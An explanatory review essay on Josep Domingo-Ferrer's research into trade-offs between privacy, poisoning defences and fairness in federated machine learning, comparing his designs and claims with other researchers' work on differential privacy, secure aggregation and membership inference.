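# Josep Domingo-Ferrer on conflicts among privacy, fairness, explainability and security in machine learning

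## What Domingo-Ferrer claims and who sees it differently

Trustworthy machine learning meets ethical and legal requirements as well as being accurate. A hospital that trains a model to predict disease wants correct predictions, but it also has to keep patients' records confidential, treat different groups of patients fairly, and protect the training from sabotage. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a computer scientist in Tarragona, and his colleagues argue that these requirements conflict with each other. More recently, he has also argued that the risk of finished models leaking their training data is smaller than the research literature suggests.

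Domingo-Ferrer is a professor at Universitat Rovira i Virgili, where he leads CYBERCAT, a cybersecurity research centre. The biography printed with his 2026 keynote, *Does machine learning compromise the privacy of training data?*, lists degrees in computer science and mathematics and an MA in philosophy from Paris Nanterre. He has worked for more than two decades on statistical disclosure control, which is about how to publish data such as census records without exposing the people in them.

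In *Privacy and Security in Machine Learning*, a July 2025 lecture at Font-Romeu, Domingo-Ferrer listed four main requirements: privacy, security, explainability and fairness. He included the right to be forgotten under privacy. Applying that right to a trained model calls for machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it no longer reflects particular training records.

### Saboteurs and eavesdroppers

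Much of his argument concerns federated learning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without sending their data to a server. The server sends each client the current model. The client trains it a little on its own records and sends back an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model and repeats the process.

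Nothing in this scheme prevents a poisoning attack, in which a client corrupts its data or its update, either to ruin the model or to make it err in a chosen way. The client might flip labels so that the model learns to mistake one kind of object for another. Or it might plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images and giving them all the same label, so that the pattern alone later triggers that label. The server can defend against these attacks by looking for updates that are far from the rest or by checking whether the model gets worse.

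The updates and the finished model also carry traces of the records used in training. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the training set has a certain disease, finding a neighbour's record there reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. An attacker can also work towards a fact about someone by testing versions of her record, each with a different diagnosis. Such attacks are easiest against a model that overfits, meaning it has learned its training data so closely that it does markedly worse on new data.

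Clients have two main defences, secure aggregation and noise. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In one simple version, pairs of clients agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee. Let F be a randomised computation, such as a training step with noise added, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two data sets that differ in one record. F gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

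Pr(F(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(F(D₂) ∈ S) + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small slack δ. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. For a data set of n records, δ needs to be far below 1/n, because a program that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

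The factor grows exponentially with epsilon, from about 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 to about 2,981 at 8. If an output would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 with someone else's record in place of yours, your record can raise that to just under 3 in 10,000 at an epsilon of 1, and to almost 30% at 8. Domingo-Ferrer calls the guarantee strong up to 1, and "pointless" at values like 8 or 14, which he attributes to Apple and Google.

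The budget is hard to keep during training because the algorithm goes over the same records many times. Under sequential composition, the epsilons of successive computations on the same data add up. A total epsilon of 1 over 100 training passes therefore allows 0.01 per pass, and since the noise is inversely proportional to epsilon, each pass needs 100 times the noise of a single release at 1. Domingo-Ferrer describes a vicious circle in which noise slows training, so training needs more passes, which in turn require more noise.

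Simple addition overstates the total privacy loss. The moments accountant, a method of tracking the privacy budget across passes, gives a tighter bound but requires allowing a small δ. With such accounting, the noise needed per pass grows roughly with the square root of the number of passes, so 100 passes need about ten times the noise of one, rather than a hundred times. Domingo-Ferrer credits the method with bringing published epsilons for centralised training down to single digits, though often still above 8.

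### How the defences collide

A server catches saboteurs by examining individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Adding noise leaves the updates visible but makes the model less accurate. In the lecture, Domingo-Ferrer calls this a "security-privacy-accuracy conflict". His general thesis is that defences for one requirement undo those for another, and that accuracy suffers. In a concept paper, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), he writes that differential privacy with meaningful parameters can cause a two-digit drop in a model's accuracy.

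In the lecture, Domingo-Ferrer explains in detail only the conflict between privacy and security, two of his four requirements. His argument about fairness relies on his group's other work on honest minority clients whose unusual updates look like sabotage.

Domingo-Ferrer argues that this conflict can be avoided if clients can communicate directly. They would exchange encrypted fragments of their updates before anything reaches the server. The server would then receive exact values that it could check without knowing which clients they came from.

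### The value graph

His most general answer to such conflicts predates the lecture by five years and concerns cybersecurity as a whole. In *Ethical Value Centric Cybersecurity*, Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia (2020) set out a method for designing technology when the values it should serve, in their case security, privacy, fairness and autonomy, conflict. The designer first identifies where these values support one another and where they clash, then draws a graph with the values as its nodes. The designer next looks for paths through the graph that satisfy all four values by using the synergies and avoiding the tensions, and finally for technologies that make such a path possible.

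A footnote in *Ethical Value-Centric Cybersecurity* defines a path as a sequence of nodes in which an edge connects each node to the next, and a Hamiltonian path as one that visits every node exactly once. Four values can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the search doesn't require a computer. Judging the relations between the values is the difficult part, and those relations depend on the technology.

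Implicit authentication shows how cryptography can remove most of the tension between security and privacy. A server can recognise its users by their behaviour, such as their browsing history, usual location and way of typing. This improves security but ordinarily gives the server an intimate profile of each user. In the value-graph paper, Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia cite their own work on this problem, and they describe the remedy in a chapter of Christen, Gordijn and Loi's *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* (2020). The server can compare present with past behaviour using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, and secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It can then check whether the user is genuine without the user having to disclose the profile.

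The two also sketch how the method could extend to any setting with conflicting values, which would include machine learning. It does not seem to have become a standard tool. *SPIDER* (2024), a later method by other researchers for weighing privacy against other values, starts from the premise that no systematic method existed. Its users also rate the strength of each interaction numerically, as different stakeholders see it. Designers need some such measure when every path involves some tension and they have to decide how much of one value to give up.

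### From managing the conflict to doubting the danger

In 2020 and 2021 Domingo-Ferrer largely took the dangers as given and asked how to guard against several at once. He addressed this question with the value graph and in a 2021 survey, written with Blanco-Justicia and others, on achieving both security and privacy in federated learning.

In a November 2023 talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, Domingo-Ferrer criticised one of the defences, differential privacy. He argued that, as researchers apply it in federated learning, it does not deliver the "ex ante" guarantees for which people value it. He said it basically adds noise, much as traditional statistical disclosure control does, so the resulting privacy has to be measured "ex post", which seldom happens. He also presented experiments in which ordinary remedies for overfitting gave a better balance of usefulness, privacy and efficiency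 than differential privacy.

The two Latin tags reflect different ways of thinking about privacy. Differential privacy sets a bound in advance that holds whatever the attacker knows. A statistician in disclosure control alters the data and then estimates how many respondents an intruder could still expose. The second approach leads to the question of how well real intruders do, which became Domingo-Ferrer's main subject in 2025. SECRYPT's *Keynote Lectures* for that year include his "Privacy Risks in Machine Learning: Truths and Myths", on how likely membership inference is to give an unambiguous result in the real world. At Font-Romeu he concluded that the literature tends to overstate how well privacy attacks work. He drew partly on a review of 13 membership inference attacks, since published as Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer's *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats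 of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). The review found that none of the attacks met all of its conditions for a realistic attack.

The September 2025 concept paper applies the argument to policy. Domingo-Ferrer writes that European rules implicitly treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing the data, which he thinks is overcautious and bad for European industry. (Competitiveness is a good reason to measure the risk carefully, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.) *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* concludes by suggesting that burdensome defences such as differential privacy "may be often unnecessary", and that trustworthy machine learning may be easier to achieve than people assumed, at least with respect to privacy.

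If he is right, part of the conflict disappears, because unnecessary defences can be left out and won't interfere with others. But his argument is least reassuring for federated learning, where the conflict is sharpest, and Domingo-Ferrer himself makes exceptions for it. A server or another client that sees the updates can try to reconstruct the data used to produce them, whereas an outsider with only the finished model has no updates to work from. And when all of a client's data concern one person, as with health readings on a phone, a general property of the data set is a fact about that person.

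Domingo-Ferrer still looks for conflicts. In the abstract of his 2026 keynote, he repeats his doubts about privacy attacks, then raises a possible conflict between machine unlearning and machine learning recorded on a blockchain, a ledger built so that nobody can erase past entries.

### Other positions

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, ask the reverse question of how the other requirements affect privacy. They measure a model's leakage by membership inference, or how easily one can tell whether a record was in the training data. In one experiment they report, on law school admissions, tighter fairness constraints raised the privacy risk of qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group. They reason that a model forced to do equally well on a small or difficult group may memorise that group's records. Explanations of a model's decisions can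 also leak information, because they indicate how uncertain the model was. Training against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, can leak information too, because it gives each record more influence on the model.

Strobel and Shokri's view of poisoning is compatible with Domingo-Ferrer's, although the two seem to contradict each other directly. Strobel and Shokri write that robustness to poisoning "aligns well with data privacy", because both require that a small change in the training data should have little effect on the model. They are describing a property of the training algorithm, while Domingo-Ferrer is describing what the server can see. A model can be fairly insensitive to any one record even if the server cannot tell which client is cheating.

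The deeper disagreement is over whether membership inference is a good way to measure leakage. If it is as weak in practice as Domingo-Ferrer says, much of the evidence of leakage cited by researchers who disagree with him has little practical importance. Some of their case would still hold, such as the finding they cite from Bagdasaryan and colleagues that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for smaller groups than for larger ones, a harm that occurs even without an attacker.

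Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Triangle*, survey fairness, interpretability and privacy in pairs and find synergies as well as tensions. They point out that a model which always gives the same answer is perfectly fair, private and easy to understand but useless, and that conflicts arise when the model must also be accurate. In one of their examples, noise added to 2020 US census data for privacy later led to unequal budgets for school districts. In another, the Apple Card's algorithm did not use gender as an input, which made it harder to check whether women were getting lower credit limits. A designer using a value graph might well have marked that omission as good for both privacy and fairness.

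Ferry and colleagues believe that careful design can reconcile the requirements in practice, a view close to Domingo-Ferrer's in 2020. In later work, he recommends older techniques from disclosure control, such as ensuring that people who look alike in the data have varied confidential values. Ferry and colleagues consider such techniques poorly suited to machine learning and lacking in formal guarantees. They treat differential privacy as the leading approach because it provides such guarantees.

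Other researchers go further and hold that nothing can replace a formal guarantee. They argue that a failed attack proves little because someone may later invent a better one. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, states that attacks give only a lower bound on what a model leaks and that auditing a model with them supplements the guarantee. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) relays the criticism that tests of informal defences have used weak attacks and missed the leakage of the most exposed records, and so can underestimate it by orders of magnitude. Differential privacy covers those records too, because it limits the ratio of an attacker's correct to false identifications. At an epsilon of 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most 2.7% of members with any attack.

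At an epsilon of 8, the same calculation rules out practically nothing, so Domingo-Ferrer dismisses such budgets. According to the survey, though, any finite epsilon is better than none. His own group's experiments partly support this view, since even very loose budgets made membership inference harder, although they reduced accuracy more than the ordinary remedies for overfitting did.

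## Whether privacy and protection against poisoning can be had together

A small example shows how secure aggregation conflicts with the search for saboteurs. Suppose five clients are training a model with one parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and a saboteur sends 10. The average is 2.8, far above anything an honest client sent. The median is 1.0, so a server that takes the median instead of the average defeats the attack.

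The server needs the five separate numbers to take a median. Secure aggregation gives it only their sum, 14.0, which five honest clients sending 2.8 each would also have produced. The server can't remove the poisoned update, or even tell from the sum alone that there is one.

Noise has a different drawback, which is that it can hide the saboteur as well as the honest clients. If every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 before sending, an honest 1.0 can easily arrive as 7 and the saboteur's 10 as 6. The server still has five numbers, but it can no longer tell from them which client to distrust, and their median will often be off by 2 or more. Weaker noise would make the saboteur stand out again but hide less about the honest clients.

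Besides looking for outliers or for a worse model, the server can defend itself by combining the updates with a rule that outliers hardly affect. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) lists this third defence and refers for details to the group's survey, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Real updates have thousands or millions of parameters, and for each one the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours.

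According to *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), noise disturbs Krum more than the trimmed mean, because it scrambles the ranking of distances on which Krum depends. The same paper points to clipping, a step in differential privacy that helps with both privacy and poisoning. Before adding noise, clients shrink any update above a set size. With a limit of 2, the saboteur's update of 10 becomes 2, and the average falls from 2.8 to 1.2. A saboteur won't clip its own update, so someone else has to enforce the limit.

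### Updates without a return address

The first of the group's two noiseless designs lets the server see each exact update but hides who sent it. A client encrypts its update so that only the server can read it, signs the package and hands it to another client. That client passes it to another client with probability *p*, and otherwise delivers it to the server. At *p* = 1/2, a package goes through two other clients on average. Senders never deliver their own updates, because the server could then guess that whoever delivered an update had written it.

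Clients need a reason to forward each other's packages, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues try to provide one through co-utility. A protocol is co-utile if nobody gains by deviating from it, everyone does better by taking part than by staying out, and no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Clients are rewarded in reputation, which starts at zero. A good update earns a fixed reward, which the sender splits with the first client to carry it, and a bad update lowers the sender's reputation by the full amount of the reward. Clients with a poor reputation struggle to find carriers, and the server discards some of their deliveries unread. Only the first carrier shares the reward because, if all carriers did, each would do best to deliver the update at once, and would then know that the client before it was the original sender.

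The signatures make it possible to punish an anonymous sender. When the server reports a bad update, the client that delivered it shows the signed package it received from the previous client, which does the same, and so on back to a client that has no such package to show. That client loses reputation. Randomly chosen clients keep the scores and trace the update, so the server doesn't learn which client was punished. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the server can't unmask a client by falsely calling its update bad. But they also make reputations public, so a server that flagged just one update could perhaps identify the sender by watching whose score fell.

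They tested the incentives in a simulation of 100 clients over 500 rounds, in which 90 clients always sent good updates and ten sent bad ones 80% of the time. Reputation tracked behaviour almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). When one good client turned bad at round 100, its reputation did not settle at the level of the other bad clients until about round 260. They used no real data or model, but labelled updates good or bad and assumed the server could tell which was which. The results therefore support the incentive scheme but provide little evidence about detecting poisoned updates.

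The design at least takes little computing time. For a model of 900,000 parameters, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues put encryption at about 0.29 seconds on a smartphone, compared with 3,111 seconds for a common form of homomorphic encryption.

Its weakness is that the server still reads whole updates. If a server can reconstruct a photograph of someone's face from an update, hiding the sender's identity gives little protection. The group made much the same criticism in its next paper, noting that a server could still run membership inference and reconstruction attacks on the unlinked updates.

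### Swapping fragments

*Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) proposes that clients mix their updates in pairs before sending them. If one client's update is (1, 2, 3, 4) and another's is (5, 6, 7, 8), they might agree on a random pattern that swaps the second and fourth values, which gives (1, 6, 3, 8) and (5, 2, 7, 4). Every value keeps its position, so the sum at each position (6, 8, 10 and 12) stays the same and the model loses no accuracy. The clients encrypt what they exchange so that neither can read the other's values. The server can decrypt the values only after the mixing.

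On average, half of the parameters in each update go to other clients. The chance that 20 particular parameters all stay with the client that computed them is about one in a million. In the five-client example, the server would still receive 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 10, and could still take a median.

For large models, though, Jebreel and colleagues consider the median and the trimmed mean too imprecise, because the error of both grows with the square root of the model's size. They use reputation again, with the server comparing each mixed update with the rest by its overall size and by the direction of its changes to the network's last layer, where label flipping shows most clearly. Clients whose updates look typical gain reputation, and those with the least typical quarter of updates lose it.

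This will sometimes penalise the wrong client. An honest client that swaps with a saboteur sends a half-poisoned update and loses reputation. But the honest client will usually find an honest partner next time (with two saboteurs among ten clients, the chance is 7 in 9), whereas the saboteur's updates look bad in every round. The server also tells clients their scores, so they can learn which partners to refuse. The server therefore assigns blame from a pattern over many rounds, whereas the earlier design had a signed trail for each update.

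The server selects participants only from clients whose reputation is at or above the first quartile, which excludes up to a quarter of clients even when all are honest. Only selected clients' scores change, so an excluded client can't regain eligibility through good behaviour and has to wait for other clients' scores to fall. This disadvantages honest clients whose data are unusual.

Jebreel and colleagues assume a semi-honest server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, and at most 20% saboteurs. They tested the design on census records (Adult), handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB). In one attack, a fifth of the clients added random noise to their updates to wreck the model. In the other, they flipped labels, for instance by marking cats as dogs. The photographs gave these results, in percent:

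| Method | Accuracy under noise attack | Cats recognised under label flipping | Cats taken for dogs under label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 80.8 | 70.7 | 14.5 |
| Averaging | 10.0 | 53.8 | 29.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.2 | 58.4 | 25.5 |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates chosen by Krum) | 78.9 | 42.6 | 39.3 |
| Fragment swapping | 79.7 | 68.9 | 13.2 |

The results on the film reviews were similar. Under label flipping, the model recognised 86.6% of positive reviews with fragment swapping and 63.6% with plain averaging, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack. On the digits, label flipping did little harm even without a defence.

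These are good results against fairly easy attacks. Jebreel and colleagues distributed the data at random, so the clients resembled one another, and they left backdoors and non-i.i.d. data (data that differ systematically between clients) to future work. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which is hard to poison, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. The group did not rely on MNIST alone, but its attacks were arguably simplistic. A more careful attacker would keep its updates within the normal range of variation.

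The privacy tests have a similar gap. A known reconstruction attack recovered private images from ordinary updates but only noise from mixed ones. However, the attack was built for unmixed updates. Jebreel and colleagues did not test whether a server that knew about the swapping could separate the mixed values back into the two original updates.

Each client sends or receives six updates per round instead of two. With a 59-megabyte model and average mobile speeds, communication takes about 287 seconds per round, up from 70. That is a burden for a phone, but much less than that of BREA, an earlier system in which every client shares data with every other. Jebreel and colleagues calculate that BREA would need about 10.9 million seconds (126 days) for one round with 100,000 clients.

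### When a client works for the server

Besides a way for clients to reach one another, both designs need clients that don't collude with the server.

With unlinkable updates, the first carrier knows which client gave it the package, and the server can read the update inside, so together they can attribute the update to that client. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues think such collusion is unlikely, because clients know each other only by pseudonyms and people seldom conspire with strangers. They add that clients would leave a server they caught colluding. These arguments are less reassuring if the server runs some of the clients itself, and such fake clients would earn excellent reputations by carrying packages faithfully.

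Fragment swapping is just as vulnerable. The two partners know which values they swapped, and the server holds both mixed updates, so if one partner reveals the pattern, the server can fully reconstruct the other's original update. If 5% of potential partners report to the server, a client that takes part in 100 rounds with random partners has a 99.4% chance of having at least one update reconstructed. Reputation doesn't screen out the informers, because their updates are good.

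Secure aggregation protects privacy much better against this kind of collusion. If the malicious client in the five-client example tells the server that it sent 10, the server learns only that the other four sent a total of 4.0. To isolate one honest client's update, the server would need three more clients to reveal theirs.

### Checking updates that stay hidden

Cryptographers propose instead to keep the updates hidden and still check them. The simplest check enforces a size limit. Each client supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. If the limit is 2, the saboteur can't get its 10 accepted. It can send at most 2, which brings the average to 1.2.

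A server can also find a median without seeing the values. In *Giskard* (2026), the participants securely count how many values are at or below a threshold, then repeat the count with other thresholds to narrow the range. Four of the five values are at most 8, so the median is no higher than 8. Four are also at most 2, and three are at most 1. Three is a majority, so the median is no higher than 1. None are at most 0.5, so the median is above 0.5, and a few more counts close in on 1.0. A saboteur can lie, but it can change each count by only one. *Giskard* also adds noise to the counts for differential privacy, so the answer is approximate. The system is meant for large networks, where a little noise in a count matters less than it would among five clients.

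Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, go further and run the trimmed mean, Krum and other rules on encrypted updates. They use two or more servers, and the updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. Doing everything under encryption would be very slow, so the system multiplies the encrypted values by a secret random number and decrypts the result. With a multiplier of 3, the five updates become 2.7, 3.0, 3.3, 3.0 and 30. Their median is 3.0, which corresponds to an original value of 1.0. (In this simplified version, the servers would still learn that one client sent ten times as much as another.) Kasyap and colleagues report speeds up to 100 times those of Prio and ten times those of ELSA, two earlier systems that also spread trust over several servers. Clients can also verify that the servers applied the rule correctly, which they can't do in either of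 the Tarragona designs.

*ByzSFL* (2025) has each client calculate how much weight its own update should get and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The weights come from FLTrust, a rule that compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean data set. According to *ByzSFL*, FLTrust can withstand more than 90% malicious clients, whereas most rules fail at around half.

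The cryptographic route has problems too. Someone has to find two or more organisations that will run servers and not collude. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server, but it warns that two well-known systems, RoFL and ACORN, were presented as private against a malicious server without a formal proof. The result of a robust rule can also reveal individual clients' values. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) analyses a trimmed mean that participants compute from the overall average and the extreme values. In the five-client example, this would reveal the values 0.9 and 10, and the 0.9 belongs to an honest client.

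Even so, this work undercuts the claim by Jebreel and colleagues that countermeasures against poisoning "require direct access by the server to the individual updates". Domingo-Ferrer was still presenting the conflict in those terms in July 2025. Yet Jebreel and colleagues themselves describe systems that compare hidden updates, such as BREA, and object mainly to their overhead. On that reading, the conflict is about overhead, which has been falling. The group's designs keep an advantage where there is only one server and the clients can't run heavy cryptography, provided that very few clients collude with the server.

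### How strong poisoning is in practice

How much any of this matters depends on how dangerous poisoning is. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that researchers had been assuming absurdly powerful attackers. Some papers let the attacker control 25% of clients, which for Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. The 20% in the fragment-swapping paper would mean 200 million. (Jebreel and colleagues make the same point about Gboard, but use it to argue that nobody needs to plan for more than 20%.)

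Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. With plain averaging of clients' updates, accuracy on photographs fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients trained on corrupted data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% tampered with their updates directly. With existing robust rules, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings, and simply limiting the size of updates protected as well as more sophisticated defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues call federated learning highly robust in practice. That seems a little generous to plain averaging, since on one handwriting data set, tampering by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%.

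In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with newer tests. Many attacks assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round, but servers usually choose clients at random. If a server picks ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients among them 99% of the time has to control 71 of the 100. Of the nine industrial platforms Chen and colleagues list, five lack secure aggregation and seven offer no stated protection against poisoning. Only IBM's has both, so the conflict between them has not yet arisen on most of these platforms.

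The results of a large benchmark are less reassuring. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations. Backdoors were especially effective. On photographs, the simplest kind worked 74% of the time on average across the defences, and overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack. When the clients' data differed, almost no defence was reliable. Against attacks on general accuracy, only FLTrust kept average accuracy near 80%, and the next best defence kept it at about 66%. These results are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied general sabotage by a tiny share of a very large number of clients, whereas every client in the benchmark took part in every round.

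For a keyboard app with millions of users, privacy conflicts only mildly with protection against general sabotage. Limiting the size of each update is enough, and zero-knowledge proofs can enforce the limit under secure aggregation. Backdoors are harder to stop, and small groups of dissimilar clients, such as hospitals, are harder to protect. In these cases the defences in the benchmark often failed even though the server could see every update, so the hospitals would gain little security by giving up privacy. They might do better to assemble a small, clean data set for FLTrust, a defence that *ByzSFL* can apply while the updates stay hidden.

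## Whether fairness and explanations conflict with privacy and security

A server that rejects unusual updates will sometimes reject updates from honest clients. Suppose nine clients send updates of about 1.0, two send 3.0 and 3.1 because their data come from a minority, and a saboteur sends −1.5. The average is about 1.1. A filter that rejects updates far from the average removes the saboteur's update and those of both minority clients, so the model learns nothing from the minority's data.

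In the same numbers, the two minority clients are close to each other and the saboteur is alone, which suggests a remedy. Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) built three detectors on this idea in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*. Two of them come from a conference paper that used a single data set, *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* (Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2020).

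### Telling minorities from saboteurs

One detector uses microaggregation, a technique from statistical disclosure control that groups similar records, with at least *k* records in each group. Minority clients publish attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity under a pseudonym, and the server groups them by these attributes. It then rejects an update only if the update is unusual within its group.

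The other two detectors use only the updates. A Gaussian mixture model describes them as a blend of several bell curves, so a minority can have its own curve, and the server rejects updates that fit none of the curves. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups updates that lie close together, and the server rejects updates with too few neighbours.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues tested the detectors on three prediction tasks:

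- whether someone in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000, with black people as the minority
- whether an Olympic athlete is at least 175 cm tall, with South Asian men as the minority
- whether a Portuguese bank's customer will open a term deposit, with divorced people as the minority

Each test had one saboteur, who held records from the minority and had flipped some of their labels, for instance by marking low earners as high earners. For comparison, an ordinary filter measured each update's distance from the average and rejected those outside a range based on the quartiles of the distances. The detectors wrongly rejected these numbers of honest minority updates over 100 rounds:

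| Data set | Minority updates sent | Ordinary filter | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1,900 | 183 | 102 | 131 | 126 |
| Athletes | 2,900 | 385 | 213 | 227 | 234 |
| Bank | 1,900 | 271 | 158 | 172 | 164 |

Microaggregation did best, with 42% to 45% fewer wrongful rejections than the ordinary filter. The totals sent were calculated assuming that every client took part in every round.

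Fairness in this paper means that the server treats minority and majority clients alike. Honest clients from both groups should be equally likely to have an update rejected, and dishonest clients from both groups should be equally likely to have one accepted. This definition doesn't cover whether the finished model treats people fairly.

By this standard, the ordinary filter was not very unfair to begin with. On the census data, the rates at which it wrongly rejected minority and majority clients differed by 2 to 2.5 percentage points in two of three settings. (The third figure, 23.8 points, looks like a misprint for 2.38.) The filter must therefore have rejected many honest majority clients too. The comparison of dishonest clients is hard to interpret because the only dishonest client held minority data.

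The accuracy figures may be too good. For black people in the census data, accuracy rose from at most 91.3% with the ordinary filter to as much as 97.8% with microaggregation. But an ordinary model trained centrally on the same data reached only 87.3%, and federated training rarely beats central training, let alone by ten points.

The number of records may explain this. The 19 minority clients had 1,500 records each, or 28,500 in total, but the data set contains only 4,228 black people. Khandpur Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they reused records, some test records may also have been in another client's training data, which would inflate the accuracy. Reuse would also make the minority clients more alike than real ones, and so easier to recognise as a group.

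The paper doesn't report how often the detectors caught the attacker. It reports the model's accuracy on the attacker's records, where a lower figure is supposed to be better. In the athletes test, the attacker had flipped three quarters of its labels. A model unaffected by the attack should match about a quarter of the attacker's labels if accuracy is measured against those, or over 90% of the true labels if it is measured against them. The reported figure is around 80% for both the ordinary filter and microaggregation, which fits neither reading and doesn't show that the new detector resisted the attack any better.

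Another test combined the detectors with a method by Zhao and colleagues for non-i.i.d. data, in which all clients share a small data set. Accuracy for minority clients rose from 81.1% to 90.8% with microaggregation. According to Khandpur Singh's thesis, *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Learning* (2023), the 81.1% already included the ordinary filter, so the gain comes from replacing that filter with microaggregation.

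### Posing as a minority

A saboteur can exploit any allowance the server makes for minorities. With microaggregation, clients describe themselves, and the server can't check whether a pseudonymous client belongs to the minority it claims.

Small groups also weaken the filter. If a group of three sends 1.0, 1.0 and 10, the average is 4 and the distances from it are 3, 3 and 6. The quartile rule used in the experiments sets the limit at 6.75, so the saboteur passes. In fact, this rule can never reject anyone from a group of three, however extreme the update. Yet Khandpur Singh and colleagues report their best results at *k* = 3, where nearly every group would have exactly three members. (They also say that *k* = 1 gives the ordinary filter, which would make sense if *k* were the number of groups. The experiments may not match the description.)

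Khandpur Singh and colleagues recommend making *k* large enough that *k* clients are unlikely to collude, but accuracy fell when they raised it to 5. DBSCAN has a similar problem because its best setting counts about five clients with nearly identical updates as a legitimate group. An attacker with five of the 50 clients could therefore pass as a minority, and DBSCAN would treat an honest minority of two as noise.

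The tests covered neither case. They included only one saboteur, and the paper leaves collusion to future work. In the census test, the minority made up 38% of the clients, although black people account for only 9% of the records. The detectors can protect a sizeable group whose members resemble one another, but they can do little to protect a single hospital with unusual patients.

All three detectors also require the server to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. Fragment swapping, the group's own privacy design, would blur the differences the detectors rely on, because a minority client that swaps half its values with a majority client no longer looks like the rest of its group. Microaggregation also reduces privacy because people are asked to publish facts such as their ethnicity or sexual orientation. A server could instead use FLTrust with a small, clean data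 set, but unless that data set included minority records, FLTrust would penalise minority clients in the same way.

### Coarser data and discrimination

Domingo-Ferrer was working on fairness and privacy before federated learning existed. In 2011 he, Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues set out a research agenda on both topics in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*. He then supervised the thesis *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), in which Hajian argued that data publishers should address discrimination and privacy risks together.

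Suppose a bank publishes its past lending decisions. To protect the applicants, it can generalise the data, for example by replacing exact jobs with broad categories, until at least *k* people share each combination of identifying attributes, a property called *k*-anonymity. It can also suppress (delete) rare records. Hajian studied how both operations affect discrimination in the data. Simple arithmetic shows that they can hide it, create it or leave it in place.

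Suppose the bank refused 80% of women and 20% of men among nurses, but 20% of women and 80% of men among drivers. If all four groups are the same size, merging the two jobs gives a refusal rate of 50% for both sexes, and the discrimination disappears from the data. Now suppose the bank refused 60% of clerks and 20% of engineers regardless of sex, and that 80 of 100 women were clerks while 80 of 100 men were engineers. Merging these two jobs gives refusal rates of 52% for women and 28% for men, so the bank now appears to discriminate by sex. Generalising an attribute unrelated to the decision would leave any existing gap unchanged.

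Hajian calls a rule against women direct discrimination. Removing sex from the data prevents a model from learning such a rule, but the model can still learn a rule against clerks, most of whom are women in this example. That would be indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral attribute stands in for the protected one.

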